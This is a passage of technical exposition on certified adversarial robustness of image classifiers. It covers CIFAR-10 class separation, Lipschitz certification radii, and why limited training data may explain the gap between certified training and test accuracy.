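The CIFAR-10 figure leaves the question open for Euclidean certificates. The Euclidean distance between two images is at least their largest difference in any single value, so it is at least 0.212. This bound guarantees room for a radius of only 0.106 around each image, which is less than 36/255. The true Euclidean distances are probably much larger, since two different photographs rarely differ in only one or two values.

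Certified training accuracy shows that the CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for certification at all three standard radii, except for at most a few training images. As in the proof by Leino and colleagues, two images with different labels must be more than 2 apart if a network correctly certifies both at radius 1. Prach and Lampert's dense network certified almost all CIFAR-10 training images at this radius, so almost all of them lie more than 2 from any other certified image with a different label. Certification at 108/255, the largest standard radius, requires a distance of only 0.85.

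Yang and colleagues also proved that separated classes allow perfect robust accuracy. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and predict the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation of length r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one.

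This theorem assumes separation among all possible images, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that very close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. The case is less clear for full ImageNet, which has ambiguous and wrong labels. If certified accuracy there stayed low even on training images, regardless of network size, that would be evidence of a real conflict.

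### Why 50,000 images may not be enough

The perfect classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof uses the distance to every possible image of each class. A learner has only the 50,000 training images, and using the distances to those instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own, even when the classes are well separated, and the nearest-neighbour classifier then mislabels it.

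Prach and Lampert constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists but is nearly impossible to learn. In their version for 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 large features, each 1 or −1, and one very small feature of size δ. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations of large features, and the sign of the small feature always matches this label.

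An ordinary classifier can classify every test example correctly by using the small feature. An attacker can erase this feature with a perturbation of length δ, so a robust classifier has to use the rule for the large features. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations and, because the rule is arbitrary, give no information about the rest. Any learning method therefore has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules. Yet a classifier that used the correct rule would be perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation shorter than 1.

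Real photographs follow more regular rules than this, so the theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is equally hard. But Prach and Lampert found similar features in CIFAR-10. They projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, and classifiers trained on these projections were still accurate. Small perturbations can erase this information, so a robust classifier cannot rely on it.

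The examples that a robust classifier needs may also be rare. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. Many lines classify every point correctly, but only one leaves the widest gap on both sides. Finding that line requires examples near the edges of the groups, while almost any examples help to find an accurate line.

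Béthune and colleagues derived a more optimistic guarantee for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when the score is below a margin m. These classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, however large the network is. Their test error must therefore approach their training error as the number of training images grows. But the bounds on the VC dimension grow as (1/m)^d and (3/m)^d, where d is the number of values in each input, so halving the margin multiplies both by 2^d. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and only 50,000 training images, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful there.

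The large gap between training and test accuracy also appears in networks without certificates. Yang and colleagues found it with three robust training methods, on both clean and attacked images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods and improved test accuracy.

Prach and Lampert found that certified test accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set, up to all 50,000 images. This is consistent with a shortage of data contributing to the gap. That explanation would be a poor one if test accuracy had stopped rising as real images were added while training accuracy stayed high.
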